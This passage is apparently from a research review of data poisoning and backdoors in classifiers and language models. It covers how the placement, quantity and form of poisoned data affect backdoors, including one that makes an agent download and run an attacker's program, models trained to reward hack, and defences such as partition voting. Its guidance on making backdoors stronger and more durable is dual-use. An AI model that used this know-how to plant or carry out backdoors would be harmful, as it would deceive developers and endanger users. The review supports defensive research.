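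Curation may well be weaker for small languages than for large ones. Few developers can read Javanese, and the software that checks translations is less reliable for it. Wang and colleagues tested two automatic filters, each set to discard the worst-scoring 20% of the Malay–Javanese data. The filter that compares the meaning of the two sentences kept 91% to almost 100% of the poisoned pairs, depending on how the researchers had made them, and the filter that checks the language kept 51% to almost 100%. A filter that treated poisoned and clean pairs alike would have kept 80%, so in most cases the filters scored the poisoned pairs higher than the genuine ones.

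Finally, poisoning a rare subject affects few outputs because few people ask about it. Suppose an attack needs poison equal to 2% of the clean documents on a disease, and that people ask about each disease in proportion to the documents about it. The attacker then needs one poisoned document for a disease with 50 clean documents and 4,000 for a disease with 200,000. But the common disease also gets 4,000 times as many questions, so each poisoned document corrupts the same number of answers. An attacker who wants to mislead as many people as possible therefore gains nothing by choosing the rare disease.

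The comparison gets worse for the attacker if the model needs some minimum number of poisoned examples to learn anything, as the *PoisonForge* results suggest. If that minimum is 50, the attacker needs roughly 50 poisoned documents or 2% of c, whichever is larger. Below 2,500 clean documents, the requirement stays at 50, so a rarer subject is no easier to attack, and each poisoned document affects fewer answers. Both numbers are illustrative, since the 2% comes from optimised pictures and nobody has measured a general minimum for text.

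This objection concerns the total damage, not the risk to someone who asks about the rare disease. An attacker with 50 documents may be able to change the model's answers to that person without noticeably affecting answers about diabetes. Few users would see the wrong answers and general benchmarks are unlikely to cover them, so the attack is also hard to notice. In the translation experiments, poisoning a small language pair also affected a much larger one, so the damage can spread beyond the rare subject. Subjects with few documents can also attract many questions, as a newly approved drug may, and an attacker could then reach a large audience with little poison.

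## Where in the data and when in training the poison appears

The same number of poisoned examples on a subject can do very different amounts of damage, depending on where they lie among the clean inputs and when the model trains on them. The local share misses these differences because it counts all poisoned examples on a subject equally.

### Leverage in a simple regression

Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its size by fitting a straight line to the sales of eleven flats, sized 50, 60, 70 and so on up to 150 square metres. The line minimises the sum of squared errors. An attacker overstates the price of one flat by £110,000. If that flat is of average size, 100 square metres, the whole line moves up by £10,000. If it is the largest flat, the line also tilts, and the predicted price of a 150-square-metre flat rises by £35,000.

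Statisticians call the ratio between the change in the prediction and the change in the label the example's leverage. For a straight line,

leverage = 1/N + (x − x̄)²/S,

where x is the size of the flat, x̄ is the average size, and S is the sum of the squared distances from that average over all N flats. Here the leverage is 0.09 for the middle flat and 0.32 for the largest. The prices don't appear in the formula, so leverage depends only on where an example lies among the others.

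The developer now adds 1,000 correctly priced flats, all of 100 square metres.

| Flat with the false price | Error in the prediction for that size, N = 11 | Error in the prediction for that size, N = 1,011 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 square metres | £10,000 | £109 |
| 150 square metres | £35,000 | £25,109 |

The new data almost eliminate the attacker's effect on average flats but reduce the effect on the largest by less than a third. A test on typical flats would miss the attack, because a false price for the largest flat moves the prediction at 100 square metres by only £109. The false price lowers the prediction for a 50-square-metre flat by about £24,900, because the line tilts while its middle stays almost fixed.

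A backdoor trigger is an extreme case of leverage. Suppose the model has an extra input that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and no clean example contains the trigger. A single poisoned example then has a leverage of 1, however large N is, because the model can fit it exactly with a weight that no clean example uses. Least squares solves directly for the best-fitting weights, but training moves a neural network toward them in small steps, which may be one reason language models need dozens or hundreds of poisoned examples instead of one.

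### Sparse regions between classes

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, apply similar reasoning to image classifiers. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and pictures of the same class tend to form a cluster. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of two classes, the region between them consists of all features z for which

|(z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ w.

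This is a band halfway between the clusters, and w sets its width. Few clean pictures fall inside it. Feng and colleagues state that relabelling a picture in the band shifts the network's weights at least ten times as much as relabelling one deep inside a cluster, but they don't tabulate the comparison.

Their argument uses an approximation for how far m poisoned examples move the weights:

shift ≈ −(η/N) · H⁻¹ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m).

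η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the i-th poisoned example. H measures the curvature of the loss on the clean data. In directions that the clean data barely constrain, H is small and its inverse is large, so the poison moves the weights further. Leverage in least squares arises in the same way.

The band also helps the attacker because a picture there is already close to the other class, so a small push changes its classification, and moving the boundary affects few clean pictures. From this, Feng and colleagues derive a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially with m. However, their approximation contains 1/N, so each poisoned example pushes less as the dataset grows. For a band of fixed width, the number of poisoned examples needed should therefore still grow with N. The proof also assumes that the poisoned examples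 act independently and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

In their experiments the attacker poisoned 0.01% of the data, which is five of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's training set. The trigger was a faint overlay that moved the features of any picture into a sparse region. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the next best attack they tested. This supports the idea that placement matters but doesn't isolate its effect, because the attacks also used different triggers, and success fell when the researchers made the overlay fainter. The attack was also not always as unobtrusive as the researchers suggest in the paper's introduction, where they put the loss in clean accuracy at less than 0.5%. On TinyImageNet, three standard networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points.

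Small datasets have fewer clean examples in sparse regions, such as those between classes. If 1% of clean inputs fall between two classes, a dataset of 1,000 has about 10 examples there and one of 100,000 has about 1,000. Five poisoned examples in that region would make up 33% of the data there in the small dataset and 0.5% in the large one.

### Poison at the start, at the end or spread out

Training adjusts the weights after each batch of examples. To test whether the order of the examples matters, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 or 10,000 examples, using the backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. They spread the poison evenly through the run, or put it all at the start or all at the end. They kept the accompanying refusals with the poison, so the rest of the run consisted of harmless instructions.

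Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through training. Placing it at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but placing it at the start mostly failed. The number of updates may explain part of this. With 32 examples per batch, a run on 1,000 examples makes about 31 updates and a run on 10,000 makes about 313. The table gives the expected number of updates that include any poison.

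| Poison count | Spread over 1,000 examples | Spread over 10,000 examples | In one block with the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 19 | 2 |
| 100 | 30 | 86 | 7 |

In another plot of the same kind of experiment, 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the start of training but not at the end. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that early poison mostly fails, unless 20 examples is an exception. It would also mean that a backdoor planted in about two updates survived the rest of the run. The researchers tested fewer poison counts at the start and end than with evenly spread poison, so the contrast may be based on very few data points.

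Souly and colleagues take the result at face value and infer that fine-tuning on harmless instructions makes the backdoor harder to learn afterwards but doesn't completely remove one already learned. They admit they have no good explanation for this. Another comparison does support the first half of the inference. When the poison came at the end, the model learned the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples in the 1,000-example runs than in the 10,000-example runs. So when all the poison comes last, a small dataset may be easier to backdoor with a given number of poisoned examples, unlike when the poison is spread evenly.

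Earlier clean data made no such difference in pretraining. The researchers took versions of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of pretraining. They trained each version at the same learning rate on batches made up entirely of poison. After four batches, all three had learned to switch to German.

Many developers steadily reduce the learning rate during training, which can also cancel the advantage of placing poison at the end. When Souly and colleagues did this, evenly spread poison worked about as well as before, but poison at the end became ineffective. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the last 2% of the examples are trained on at an average of 1% of the initial rate. Attackers rarely control the order of the data, since developers usually shuffle it. The end position matters mainly when a developer adds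 a new supplier's examples to the end of a dataset without shuffling.

### Batch density and learning rate

Souly and colleagues varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch and the spacing of those batches during Pythia's pretraining, to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of the number of updates. Each batch held 1,024 texts. Poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of a poisoned batch, and poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing had little effect. When poisoned batches contained more poison, planting the backdoor took slightly fewer updates but more poisoned examples in total.

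Souly and colleagues hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps, or updates, on poisoned data. Examples in the same batch all act on the same version of the model, so their effects largely overlap, whereas an example in a later batch can build on what the model has already learned. If only the number of updates mattered, an attack using batches with 50% poison would need five times as many poisoned examples as one using batches with 10%. The real increase must be smaller, because the denser batches needed somewhat fewer updates.

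*Homeopathic Learning* found that poison can also be spread too thinly to work. In one experiment, the poison was lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer in German. Another model, trained on these lists mixed with clean ones, learned to answer in German when the user gave a particular name. The researchers used 500 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones, changed only the batch size, and did three runs at each size.

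| Batch size | Average poisoned lists per batch | Runs that produced any German answers | Highest rate of German answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | None of 3 | 0% |
| 32 | 0.16 | None of 3 | 0% |
| 64 | 0.32 | None of 3 | 0% |
| 128 | 0.64 | 1 of 3 | 30% |
| 256 | 1.27 | All 3 | 24% |

The smallest batches gave the model 16 times as many updates as the largest, and it still learned nothing from the poison. This conflicts with a simple version of the hypothesis, in which more separate updates always help the attacker. But poisoning doesn't always require about one poisoned example per batch. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the effect persisted among 400,000 clean ones, at an average of 0.48 poisoned lists per batch. Souly and colleagues also planted their German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo with a batch size of 1, even though fewer than one batch in a thousand contained poison at the largest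 dataset size. The poisoned lists contain no German words, so each may give too weak a signal to have much effect alone.

The learning rate had a clearer effect. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples at different learning rates. Reaching 80% attack success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest, which was one sixteenth as large. This was a 4.5-fold increase, smaller than the 16-fold increase expected if the learning rate times the number of poisoned examples had to reach a fixed total. Lowering the learning rate still raised the poison share needed from 2% to 9%, while a hundredfold increase in clean data had no clear effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

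### How later clean training erodes a backdoor

After Pythia's backdoor had reached nearly 100% success, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 updates. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though one backdoor that faded faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates.

In another run, five batches of pure poison came shortly before the end of pretraining, followed only by clean batches. The attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, so going from 10 to 100 updates reduced it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The clean text also quickly stopped the model from reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor more precise and harder to notice long before removing it.

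Fine-tuning on harmless instructions eventually removed the backdoor from Llama. When the poison came at the start, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. At 32 examples per batch, this is about 3,100 updates, although the paper gives 32,000 steps.

### A backdoor that survived the training of an agent

A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive much more subsequent training than this. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. This took three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and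 reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

The paper's main result is a success rate of about 92% for the largest model, where a test request counts as a success if at least one of 32 responses contains the malicious command. This rate can be much higher than the chance that any single response contains the command. For example, a model that gave the command in 2% of its responses, independently of the request, would score 48%. The next table therefore also gives the share of single responses that contained the command. One trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that a user might mention, and the other was a rare string of characters. All figures are averages of three training runs.

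| Parameters | File path, at least 1 of 32 | File path, single response | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

An agent that runs a stranger's program half the time is still a serious failure, and the later training did not reduce it. For the largest model and the file path, the 32-response rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. It was only 30.2% right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so testing a model at that point could badly underestimate a backdoor.

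The first clean stage alone made five passes through about 144,000 examples, or roughly 11,000 updates, which is more clean training than it took to remove the backdoor from Llama. One likely reason for the difference is the amount of poison. In this corpus 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents, while 250 were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 documents, no backdoor remained after the clean stages. With 2,500 documents, the largest model gave the malicious command in 0.07% of responses to the rare string. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor may therefore be far too low to make it last, although the backdoor Hu and colleagues tested also involved a more complex behaviour than producing gibberish.

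The form of the poison also mattered. With the same trigger and the same share of the data, documents that described the malicious rule in ordinary prose led to the 92.7% rate, while imitation conversations that showed it being followed led to 3.2%.

### Whether larger models retain more poison

The three models in the main experiment were trained on the same text, so neither the count nor the share of poison can explain why the largest was the most affected. But the results varied widely between runs. For the file path, the middle-sized model's 32-response rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. In one additional run, a model of that size scored 20.8% on the rare string after 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller corpus, while the largest model scored 0.8% after the same number in the full corpus.

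*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for poison without a trigger. The poisoned texts praised one company over a rival. When they were 0.1% of the pretraining data, they made models of all sizes favour that company 19 to 21 percentage points more often. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this increase, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The largest model had even read 20 times as much poison as the smallest, because the researchers increased the training text in proportion to model size.

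Before the clean fine-tuning, the total amount of poison predicted the effect better than its share of the training data did. When 0.001% of the data was poisoned, the preference rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. At 0.01%, the smallest model was trained on half as much poison as the largest was at 0.001%, and its preference rose by 9.5 points. This comparison is only suggestive because the models also differ in size.

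The lack of a trigger could explain why Graf and colleagues saw larger models lose more of the effect, since ordinary chat can act directly on untriggered behaviour. But they also measured which of two answers a model assigned a higher probability, not what an agent did, and all but one of their models had fewer than 1 billion parameters. Together, the two papers don't show that larger models generally retain more poison.

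### Short fine-tuning runs on small datasets

If a developer shuffles 50 poisoned examples into a dataset of 1,000 and makes one pass, about 19 clean examples follow the last poisoned one on average. In a dataset of 100,000, about 1,960 do. Both numbers are far below the 100,000 clean examples that removed Llama's backdoor, so later clean data offers little protection in a shuffled run at either size. Fine-tuning is also usually the last stage of training, so no later stage adds more clean data.

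Developers with little data often make several passes through it, which may multiply the effect of each poisoned example. Pallakonda and colleagues left open whether their agent needed many different poisoned conversations or just many exposures to them. For the number lists, the number of exposures seems to matter most. *Homeopathic Learning* compared one pass through 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists with ten passes through a tenth as many of each, keeping the number of updates almost the same. The single pass produced German answers 84.0% of the time, and two sets of ten-pass runs produced them 72.0% and 76.7% of the time. If ordinary backdoors behave similarly, 20 poisoned examples in a run of five passes could do nearly as much as 100 in a single pass. A developer who raises the learning rate to get more out of a small dataset also increases the effect of each poisoned example.

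A short training run is also unlikely to remove a backdoor that a model already contains. One pass through 1,000 harmless examples is a hundredth of the clean data that removed Llama's backdoor, and the agent's backdoor persisted through far more. However, far fewer examples can work if they directly teach the opposite of the unwanted behaviour.

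## When adding clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can activate poison that would otherwise have almost no effect, although it weakens poison that has no trigger and hardly affected the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that some poisoned datasets create a backdoor only when mixed with contrast examples, which are clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. Their full paper is *Homeopathic Learning*.

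### Number lists that teach German

In the main experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on lists of numbers that made it answer in German when the user gave a particular name. Other copies of the model wrote both the poisoned lists and the clean ones, which were for users who gave other names or none. After training, the researchers asked the model everyday questions.

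After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists reduced the poisoned share of the data from 100% to 4.8%, but the model then answered in German 72.0% of the time when the user gave the trigger name, and never when the user gave another name or none.

The larger dataset also meant more training, because each run made ten passes through its data. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 updates, the same number used for the largest mixture. The model still never answered in German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists for nearly as long produced at most 4.0% German answers. They ran these controls only for the largest mixture, so extra updates could still explain part of the increase at smaller amounts of clean data.

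A second design avoids this problem by keeping the dataset at 30,000 lists and varying the share that is poisoned. The rate of German answers was 0% when all the lists were clean, rose to 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell to 0% when all were poisoned. In separate runs, the rate peaked at 46.0% when 35% of the lists were poisoned, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain. Versions with Spanish and French showed the same rise and fall.

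None of the usual measures predicts this effect. An attacker with 30,000 poisoned lists achieved nothing, while one with 9,000 succeeded more than half the time, so a higher count or share of poisoned lists doesn't always help the attacker. The local share doesn't predict the effect either, because it equals the overall share when measured among all number lists and is 100% in every mixture when measured among prompts with the trigger name.

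When the researchers removed the trigger names from all the examples, the rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

A model can pick up a trait from number lists unrelated to it, mainly when the model starts from the same weights as the one that generated the lists. The effect might have been specific to this kind of learning, so the researchers also tested three kinds of data that don't rely on it.

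In one experiment, the poisoned examples paired requests for a bird's name with outdated names from an 1838 book. Training on such names can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. The clean examples used names from the same book that people still use.

Another experiment used reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's stated scoring rule without doing the task properly. Each poisoned example paired an instruction to reward hack with an answer that did so. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, hoping the model will behave well without them. The clean examples paired an ordinary instruction with ordinary answers. The researchers then measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

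The last experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The clean examples were digits from 0 to 4 with no patch and their correct labels. Every training set also contained 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, none of which had the patch. The experiment tested whether adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 would make the network classify it as a 7.

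| Experiment | Poison alone | Mixture | Effect with trigger, poison alone | Effect with trigger, mixture | Effect without trigger, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German from number lists | 5,000 | 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century answers, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 600 poisoned, 20,000 clean | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers | 970 | 194 poisoned, 776 clean | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
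| Digits read as 7 | 500 | 500 poisoned, 9,000 clean | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The bird-name percentages are probably too high. A language model judged the answers, and when a person checked 220 that it had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The control for extra training was also weaker here. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, on either 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples or 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean ones, with the same amount of training. The rate of 19th-century answers was 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples and 77.3% with 600, so long training on mostly clean data is not enough to produce the higher rate. This comparison doesn't show what longer training on the 600 poisoned examples alone would have done.

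Runs that all used a fixed total of 5,000 bird names and trained for the same length of time provide better evidence. For Qwen3-8B, the average rate was between 39% and 61% when 2% to 15% of the examples were poisoned, but at most 4.9% when 60% or more were.

The misalignment experiment had the smallest effect but was better controlled, because every run used 970 examples and the same number of updates. With a fifth as many poisoned examples, the model gave misaligned answers more than twice as often. The researchers reported each run at its worst point, which slightly inflates the figures. A model trained only on clean examples gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. An instruction that merely resembled the trigger also raised the rate, to 9.5% in the same mixture.

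In the digit experiment, the number of updates was also fixed, so adding clean digits cut the number of times the network trained on each poisoned digit from about 38 to about 8. The attack on the other digits still became six times as successful. Without the clean data, the poison also made the network classify 83.5% of ordinary digits from 0 to 4 as 7, an error that any test would reveal. Adding clean digits removed this error but left a backdoor that ordinary testing would miss.

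### A regression model of contrast

*Homeopathic Learning* explains the effect with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the square of each weight. The penalty keeps the weights small, much as fine-tuning keeps a model close to where it started.

Suppose that each of 100 poisoned examples has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), and shows the unwanted trait at full strength, 1. The two features always occur together, so the data can't reveal which of them goes with the trait. With a penalty of 10, ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

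100(1 − b_task − b_trigger)² + 10(b_task² + b_trigger²).

The two weights play identical roles, so they share the effect equally, and each comes out at 100/210, or 0.48. Now add 1,000 clean examples that have the task feature but neither the trigger nor the trait. Each of them adds an error of b_task², which turns the expression into

100(1 − b_task − b_trigger)² + 1,010·b_task² + 10·b_trigger².

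A large task weight now greatly increases the loss, so the minimum is at a task weight of 0.01 and a trigger weight of 0.90. An input with the trigger but a different task therefore shows 90% of the trait instead of 48%. On the poisoned examples themselves, the sum of the two weights falls slightly, from 0.95 to 0.91, so the clean data has moved the trait from the task to the trigger without making it stronger overall.

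In this example poison alone would already create half a backdoor, whereas in the experiments it created almost none. The paper's own version accounts for this with unequal penalties. The kind of request and the format of the answer make up much more of an example than a name does, so a small change to the task weight has a large effect on the output. Regularisation, the general term for such penalties, therefore favours the task. Let A be the resulting penalty on the task and B the much larger one on the trigger. With m poisoned and c clean examples,

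trigger weight = 1 / (1 + B/m + B/(A + q·c)).

The number q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The table uses q = 1 and, for the unequal case, the paper's illustrative values of A = 50 and B = 1,500.

| Penalties (A, B) | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Task weight | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
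| 10, 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 50, 1,500 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 50, 1,500 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The everyday questions in the German test contained the trigger name but no list of numbers, so only the trigger weight mattered. A model that has linked German almost entirely to number lists will answer such questions in English. The last value, 0.76, can't be compared directly with the measured 72.0%, because the researchers didn't fit the constants to the data and a weight is not a rate of German answers.

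The formula also produces the rise and fall at a fixed dataset size. B/m is large when there is little poison, and the other fraction is large when there is little clean data, so the trigger weight peaks in between. For a large dataset, the peak is at a poison share of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% for perfectly matched clean data. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% would require a q of about 0.2 to 0.3, which is surprisingly low because the clean and poisoned lists had the same format.

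Measurements inside two of the models give the explanation some support. The researchers compared the shift in each model's internal activity with the shift caused by an instruction to speak German. In a model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, activity had shifted slightly in the same direction, both with the trigger name and with other names, although the model answered in English. In a model trained on 5,000 of these lists and 100,000 clean ones, the shift with the trigger name was six times as large. With other names, its activity moved in a mostly unrelated direction.

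In ridge regression, the weight on the trigger can also rise and then fall as the poison share grows, without this kind of confusion between features. Flynn and colleagues show that this happens when the trigger is strong enough in training. But in their main formula, the weight never falls more than a ninth below its peak for shares up to 50%, which is far too little to explain an attack that goes from 58.7% to nothing.

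### Which clean data and how much poison

The effect was stronger when the clean data was more similar to the poison. In the bird-name experiment with 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers 60.1% of the time when the clean examples were modern names for the same birds, and 39.8% when they were other names from the old book. In separate runs with general instructions as the clean data, the rate was at most 0.5%.

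General instructions also didn't activate the number lists. Replacing half of the clean lists with general instructions weakened the effect from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 6.7% with poison alone. One set of general instructions raised it to 9.7% and closely matched examples raised it to 15.7%, while maths problems didn't raise it. A developer therefore can't assume that only near-copies of the poisoned task change the poison's effect.

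Even with contrast from clean data, the attack needs a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones never made Qwen3-8B answer in German. With 500, each run's highest rate of German answers averaged 21.3% across runs, and with 1,500 it averaged 78.0%. The formula has a similar limit, because the trigger weight can't exceed 1/(1 + B/m) however much clean data there is.

Enough poison can work without clean data for contrast. Gemma-3-4b-it produced no German after training on 15,000 poisoned lists alone, but its highest rate of German averaged 26% with 50,000 lists and reached 100% with 200,000. The variety of the lists seems to matter, not just the number of exposures. Fifty passes through the 15,000 lists (750,000 exposures) produced no German, while ten passes through 50,000 lists (500,000 exposures) produced some. The regression formula can't explain these results,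 because without clean data its trigger weight stays below A/(A + B), about 3% in the paper's example, whatever the amount of poison.

Some poison works without clean data to provide a contrast. The researchers also tested risky financial advice, with an instruction to be malicious as the trigger. In one set of runs, training on 200 or more poisoned examples alone made at least 44.0% of answers misaligned when that instruction was present. Adding clean data mostly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, as in the earlier experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

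Clarke and colleagues demonstrated the effect only in small models and on datasets they had built themselves. They didn't test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models, and nearly all their language-model runs trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. When they trained all of Gemma's weights, it learned the German backdoor in all nine runs but lost it in six. They also changed the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the backdoor less stable. The result also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With plain gradient descent, Gemma never learned to answer in German.

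### Testing a small dataset before merging

A small dataset from a single source may contain no contrast examples, because its examples all share the same template, author or subject. Suppose a hospital group plans to combine records from many clinics and first tests each clinic's data by fine-tuning a model on it. One clinic's 5,000 records are poisoned, and all have a heading that no other clinic uses. If these records behave like the number lists, the test won't reveal the poison. Once the group adds 100,000 similar records without the heading, a model trained on the combined data can learn to misbehave whenever the heading appears.

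Making the test longer or larger may not help, since 20 times as much training or 20 times as much poison did not reveal the German backdoor in Qwen3-8B. Ordinary tests after the merger could also miss it, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. One set of clean data can activate several poisons. In another experiment, a single model trained on 30,000 clean lists, plus 3,000 poisoned lists for each of five languages, learned to answer five names, each in a different language.

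This could happen without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If the finance specialist has an unwanted trait, the subject of finance could act as the trigger and the other specialists' outputs as the contrast. *Homeopathic Learning* raises this possibility but does not test it.

Later training can also activate poison without contrast examples. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) describes agents fine-tuned on data that taught them to call an outside tool controlled by the attacker. Right after fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. The agents then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker had set up the tool to return correct answers, so calling it earned extra reward. The attack's success rate rose to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on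 a separate set of test inputs.

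## Defending a small dataset

Testing one supplier's data on its own can miss poison that becomes active after the data is merged with other data, so developers also need defences for the combined dataset and the finished model. Several of these defences work well only with plenty of clean data, while others are practical mainly because there is so little data to check.

### A vote among separately trained models

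Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps.

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. The rule uses only the content of the example itself, such as the sum of a picture's pixel values, so an attacker can't move an example to another part by adding others.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part. The order of the examples and the random settings are fixed, so the same part always produces the same model.
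3. Every model votes on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

An inserted example lands in one part and can therefore change only one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result can't change as long as the number of inserted examples, m, satisfies

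m < (a − b)/2.

The best case is a unanimous vote, where the gap is k. If each model needs n₀ examples, the developer can have at most k = N/n₀ models, so the limit becomes

m < N/(2n₀).

This is the same N/n₀ scaling as in the Lethal Dose Conjecture. With n₀ = 100, a dataset of 1,000 examples provides 10 voters and tolerates at most 4 poisoned examples, because a fifth could produce a tie. A dataset of 100,000 provides 1,000 voters and tolerates at most 499. If the attacker replaces examples instead of adding them, the limits fall to 2 and 249, because each replacement can alter both the part that loses an example and the part that gains one.

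Votes are rarely unanimous. If 70% of the models choose the right label and the rest all choose the same wrong one, an ensemble of 10 models tolerates one poisoned example and an ensemble of 1,000 tolerates 199.

Developers don't need a clean copy of the data to calculate how many poisoned examples a vote can withstand. If models trained on a possibly poisoned dataset vote 10 to 0, removing up to four poisoned examples could not change the result. The guarantee also holds for inputs that contain a trigger, so it covers backdoors.

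### How many voters a dataset can support

More voters allow a larger gap, but each one learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to be labeled correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
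|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are about the same size, but the best robustness result for MNIST is more than 50 times higher because digits are much easier to learn. When MNIST was split into 3,000 parts, each model trained on only 20 images and was right about half the time, yet the models' combined vote was right 93.4% of the time. On the other two datasets, using more than 50 models reduced both accuracy and robustness.

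Even a million examples can be too few to divide among several models that vote on each prediction. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. A single model identified 52.5% of the test pictures correctly, but accuracy fell to 35.9% with three voters and 18.3% with sixteen. Wang and Feizi suggest N/n₀ as an estimate of how many voters a dataset can support, where N is the number of training examples and n₀ is the number one model needs for acceptable accuracy. A developer considering ten voters can check this with little compute by first training one model on a tenth of the data.

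Training many voters can take less time than training a single model. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of voters grew, and sixteen voters took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. Classifying the 50,000 test pictures was slower, however, taking 78 seconds instead of 14.

### Getting more from the same examples

Since the limit is N/(2n₀), halving n₀ raises it as much as doubling N. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture, tested this with data augmentation, or training on altered copies of each picture, for example with shifted colours or a slight rotation. The model learns from the copies which differences don't matter, so it needs fewer original pictures.

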